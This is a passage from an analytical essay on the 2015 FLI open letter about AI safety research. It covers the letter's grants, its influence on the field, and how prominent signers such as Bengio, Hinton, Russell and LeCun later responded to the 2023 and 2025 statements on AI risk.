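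Money does not explain the applications very well either, because the grants were small. Many paid around $60,000 a year for three years, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists they had a better chance if they asked for under $100,000. GiveWell staff spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing, and suspected that the small budgets had deterred some strong proposals from leading institutions. People at well-funded laboratories who stayed in the competition for so little money were probably interested in the subject.

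The small budgets may also have kept out the researchers whose beliefs are most in dispute. GiveWell thought the small budgets might partly explain why few of the winners worked on deep learning. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio are not on the list of recipients.

In a statement that Etopia News (2015) published, Dietterich, as president of AAAI, welcomed the grants and urged other funders to join in. He also complained that a CNET article about the grants had misled readers, among other things about what AI systems might "someday soon" become. He evidently wanted both more safety research and less alarm.

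### How far the letter made the field grow

By the time of Open Philanthropy's review, the winners had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The reviewers thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. They considered another nine promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants. Eight other awards had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which took AI risk seriously early on, and the reviewers thought them somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. So perhaps a third of the awards clearly added something, though the reviewers had not studied the projects in depth and said they had little confidence in these judgements.

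An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Government funding for ordinary academics can change a field more than a one-off grant competition because it recurs every year.

The San Juan meeting may also have influenced Open Philanthropy. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) says its staff had been investigating why computer scientists paid so little attention to the arguments about AI risk. When they heard about the conference, they paused the investigation and went. They made AI risk a priority in March 2015, and in August 2016 they recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for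 Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. That grant was nearly as large as FLI's whole first round. But the staff already knew the arguments and thought the stakes were high before they were invited, so they might have made the same decisions without the conference.

Other developments also helped AI safety grow in those years. Bostrom's book was selling well, and neural networks were improving quickly, which gave safety researchers real systems to study and companies a reason to hire them. Some of the people who built the field were already entering it, regardless of the letter. Dario Amodei, who sat on the FLI review panel and later co-founded Anthropic, was advising Open Philanthropy at the time. So was Jacob Steinhardt, who used FLI money for a workshop at the 2016 ICML conference. The letter probably sped up the field's growth and made the subject more respectable, but I would distrust any attempt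 to put a number on its effect.

Russell is the only one of the first twenty signers who clearly rebuilt his work around controlling advanced AI soon after the letter. Selman joined him as one of the new centre's co-investigators and collaborators, as Open Philanthropy announced, but kept his post at Cornell. Legg had wanted to work on the problem since his dissertation, and DeepMind hired a safety team. Most of the other famous signers continued their existing research, which is roughly what one would expect if they thought the letter sensible and the danger remote, though some worried scientists might have done the same.

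In August 2015, GiveWell staff who had been at the San Juan conference wrote that they were uncertain how far the signers had meant to support research on loss of control. GiveWell saw reason for concern either way. If the signers had meant to support that research, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and if they had signed without engaging with the question, the people best placed to examine the danger were not examining it.

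This argument seems to hold whatever the evidence shows. It is better than it looks, because a possible danger that no expert has checked is worth checking. But accepting its second half means accepting most of what people who call the letter a shallow endorsement believe about the signers.

### Two much starker statements

In 2023 the signers of the 2015 letter had a chance to sign a stronger statement, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May. It calls on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, along with other large dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. That is the whole text, and David Krueger came up with the idea of using a single sentence.

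The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains in its preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it aims to create common knowledge of how many experts share them. This is the theory of latent concern. If it is right, the 2015 letter did not end researchers' silence about these risks. It may only have made it acceptable to talk about safety in general, leaving a researcher who feared extinction in 2022 nearly as exposed as one who had feared it in 2014.

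In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) went further. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. FLI's counter later passed 134,000 signatures, so the total is again very weak evidence about AI researchers.

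Anyone who honestly signed the 2023 statement must have thought it possible that AI would end humanity. That alone makes the statement far more informative than the 2015 letter. But signers did not have to say how extinction would happen, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed without worrying about loss of control.

The 2025 signers explicitly mention control and ask governments to forbid the development of superintelligence, which several large companies are trying to build. Even so, some people have read the text more mildly. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes Russell, who signed, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*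 defends the text by arguing that people who expect no superintelligence for years should also expect no practical effect for years. It also reports policy writer Dean Ball's objection that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

### The first twenty names

FLI's page for the 2015 letter first lists twenty AI researchers and company founders, from Stuart Russell to Toby Walsh. FLI lists them for their prominence, so they cannot be treated as representative of all 11,251 signers.

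| Of the first twenty signers in 2015 | 2023 statement on extinction risk | 2025 Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, Peter Norvig, Guruduth Banavar | Signed | Not confirmed |
| Thomas Dietterich, Francesca Rossi, Dileep George, Scott Phoenix, Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni, Michael Wooldridge, Leslie Kaelbling, Tom Mitchell, Toby Walsh | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
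| Total | At least 10 | At least 3 |

Both totals are minimums. The Center for AI Safety's page shows only part of its list by default. The three names for 2025 come from the statement's front page and the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, and others of the twenty may be among the many thousands of names listed below them.

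At least half of the group signed a warning about human extinction eight years after signing a letter that mentioned only "pitfalls". This does not show that they were already worried about extinction when they signed the first letter. AI had improved enormously in the meantime, which may have changed their minds. These twenty were also much more likely to be invited to sign than an ordinary conference author was, because the organisers of such statements write to famous people first.

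The earlier statements of the ten who signed in 2023 are more useful than the count. Russell and Legg had published their worries before 2015, while Bengio and Selman had told Popular Science that superintelligence was not much of a worry for people in their field. Horvitz had spoken of "mixed feelings", and Banavar had talked about privacy when FLI asked him in 2017.

Selman's case is the best documented. He was calm in 2009 and again in January 2015, but by 2023 he was willing to call the risk of extinction a global priority. His reasons, according to the Future of Life Institute's undated profile *Bart Selman*, are that AI capabilities are increasing rapidly and that nobody can fully understand where AI is heading. He wants research "to guard against potential existential risks". He changed his mind, unless he had spent years misleading journalists and colleagues and giving technical arguments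 he didn't believe.

People can sign even a stark text casually. Moshe Vardi signed the 2023 pause letter although he disagreed with almost every line of it, and he also signed the extinction statement. He had received an FLI grant in 2015 for a summit on AI and the future of work.

### Why a name may be missing

A person whose name is missing may still take the danger seriously. Some people never received an invitation, some dislike petitions, and others think the risk is real but disagree with the wording. Bill Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar principles because he thought they were too weak. Dietterich is not on the displayed part of the 2023 list, but he signed the statement against Anthropic in 2026.

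Employers also affect what researchers say publicly. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He was Google's most famous scientist, so less famous ones presumably felt even less free to speak.

Hassabis and Legg signed the extinction statement while running Google's AI laboratory, so Google did not stop everyone from signing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* listed executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, but none from Meta. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that LeCun, who then worked at Meta, had not signed. At least one research scientist from Meta's AI division did sign, so the company evidently had no rule against it, though a scientist there could see that management was not keen.

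The conflict was much sharper for the 2025 statement. Hassabis could call preventing extinction a global priority and go on building advanced AI, on the grounds that his company would be careful, but he could hardly ask governments to forbid that work. Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence" about two weeks after the statement appeared. Russell and Bengio were professors and Hinton had retired from Google, so none of the three confirmed signers was asking for a ban on his own employer's product. The fall from ten names to three was therefore due more to people's jobs than to any change in how worried they were.

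### Bengio's account of himself

Yoshua Bengio has written more than any other signer about why he was calm for so long. In 2015 his main worry was "fear-mongering". By 2023 he was signing warnings, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, to develop AI that is safe by design. With his reputation, he could have spent those years on almost anything, so there is little doubt that his later concern is sincere.

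He described the change in an August 2023 essay about the psychology of AI researchers who confront catastrophic risks. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but after ChatGPT came out, he thought it might take five to twenty years. He read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable, and that he and his colleagues had been racing to build such agents anyway.

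He also tried to explain why he had not reached this view sooner. He wrote that it is painful to face the idea that one's own work may have contributed to something very destructive, and that people tend to dismiss such thoughts or take comfort in reassuring arguments. In later interviews he has said that he should have seen the danger earlier and had wanted to feel good about his work.

By his own account, Bengio had kept the question at a distance, so he had no settled worry to hide. In a secret ballot in January 2015, he would probably have answered much as he answered Popular Science.

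Simple ignorance doesn't explain Bengio's late change of mind either. Krueger was raising the subject in Bengio's own group from 2013 onwards. Bengio signed a letter with a discussion of uncontrollable AI attached, and at Asilomar in 2017 he heard speakers call for an end to the taboo. Two respectable venues were not enough to alarm him, and he stayed calm for about six more years, until a chatbot changed his mind in a few months.

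Avoidance may also be an explanation that seems right only in hindsight. Someone who now finds the danger obvious has to explain why he once missed it, and "I did not want to look" is a natural answer. A simpler explanation is that computers in 2015 could barely caption a photograph, so it was reasonable to think that human-level AI was far away. I don't think anyone, including Bengio, can say how much each contributed. Both explanations count against the idea that he was hiding a fear when he signed.

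His forecasts have changed. In his comment on the 2025 statement, which The Daily Beast quotes, he wrote that AI systems "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years".

### Hinton and the date

Geoffrey Hinton gave his reasons in a series of interviews when he left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He told MIT Technology Review that he had suddenly switched his views.

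Large language models have far fewer connections than a human brain yet hold far more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to Hinton that their way of learning might be better than the brain's. If a thousand copies of a model are each trained on something different, they can also pool the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what the others learned. People have to explain things to one another in sentences, which is much slower. Hinton had spent much of his career trying to make computers learn more like brains and had assumed that this would improve them, but he now suspected that their way of learning was already better.

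The campaign group PauseAI quotes him as saying that it might be sensible to stop developing these systems "if you take the existential risk seriously, as I now do." The word "now" implies that he had not taken the risk seriously before. In the same talk, he said it would be naive to expect anyone to stop.

His remarks at the Royal Society in 2015 show, however, that he already doubted whether people could control smarter machines, though he expected none before 2070. In 2023 he mainly revised the date. People can believe that something terrible will probably happen in sixty years and hardly think about it, as most do with their own death. Whether he had a hidden worry depends partly on the definition, since he held the belief without advertising it but does not seem to have been afraid.

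Hinton gave up less by leaving Google than a younger man would have, as he was 75 and had been thinking of retiring. His work since then is better evidence of concern. He gave interviews for years and joined Bengio, Russell and others in writing "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" for *Science*. University of Oxford (2024) announced the paper in May 2024, in a press notice that includes the complaint that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do.

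### How far back the later evidence reaches

The twenty names show who was alarmed in 2023, but the dispute is about January 2015. The 2023 list doesn't distinguish a signer who was secretly afraid in 2015 from one who first considered the danger in 2022.

Asking signers to remember what they thought does not solve this. People adjust their memories to fit what they now believe, as Kuran observed of revolutions. An alarmed scientist has a reason to say "I always had doubts", because it makes him look far-sighted. A campaigner may instead exaggerate how calm he used to be, because a convert is a more persuasive witness than someone who has been saying the same thing for twenty years.

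Journalists recorded what Bengio, Selman and Hinton said in 2015, so we do not have to rely on their memories. Bengio remembers having been dismissive, and Hinton remembers having thought that superhuman AI was several decades off. Both recollections match the record, although Hinton has said less about the pessimism he expressed to Bostrom. None of the three claims to have been hiding a fear from his colleagues, even though such a claim would have done them no harm and would have made them look prescient.

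These are only three people, and all were eminent enough to have little to lose by speaking up in 2015. If many people hid their concern, they would more likely have been students and junior researchers, and nobody has traced what happened to them.

### Russell

Stuart Russell's signature did express a worry about loss of control, as his conduct before and after the letter shows. In a 2013 public talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, he called the arrival of superintelligent AI the biggest event in the future of humanity. In 2014 he co-wrote the newspaper article with Hawking. After the letter he received FLI's largest project grant, started the Berkeley centre, and in 2019 published the book *Human Compatible*, which proposed that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since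 they may know something it does not.

PauseAI quotes his view that if the field keeps to its current approach, "we will eventually lose control over the machines". He has said similar things for more than a decade, so the advances of 2023 may have made his warnings more urgent but did not cause his concern. He is also a poor example of hidden concern, because by January 2015 he had been voicing his concern publicly for well over a year.

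### The two who stayed sceptical

Yann LeCun signed the same letter, and his view has hardly changed. When the extinction statement came out in May 2023, he wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, mostly because it did not exist yet. He thought it was too early to discuss how to make it safe until somebody had a basic design for even dog-level AI. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as a threat to humanity's survival was "complete B.S."

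His reasons are much the same as in 2015, before Meta had any stake in the argument over extinction, though people who distrust his position point out that he worked for the company. He has long argued that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that would build something different. If he had only been repeating his employer's line, he would not have staked his career on the claim that the whole industry, including Meta, was on the wrong track.

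LeCun has always thought that making AI safe takes deliberate work. He proposes AI systems that can act only to fulfil objectives people have given them, within guardrails that the designers build in. Russell doubts that anyone can write objectives and guardrails good enough for a very capable machine.

Oren Etzioni remained as sceptical as he had been in 2015, but he now specified the evidence he wanted to see. In a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, he compared the signs of approaching human-level AI to the canaries that miners carried to detect gas. People should start to worry if the canaries began to collapse, and in his view they had not. One canary was a fully self-driving car. Another was a system that could formulate a learning problem for itself, which human researchers still had to do.

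Driverless taxis have since become common in several American cities, so at least one of Etzioni's warning signs seems to be appearing. Etzioni himself worked on a different danger. In 2024 he launched TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that gave journalists free tools for detecting faked images, audio and video during the American election campaign.
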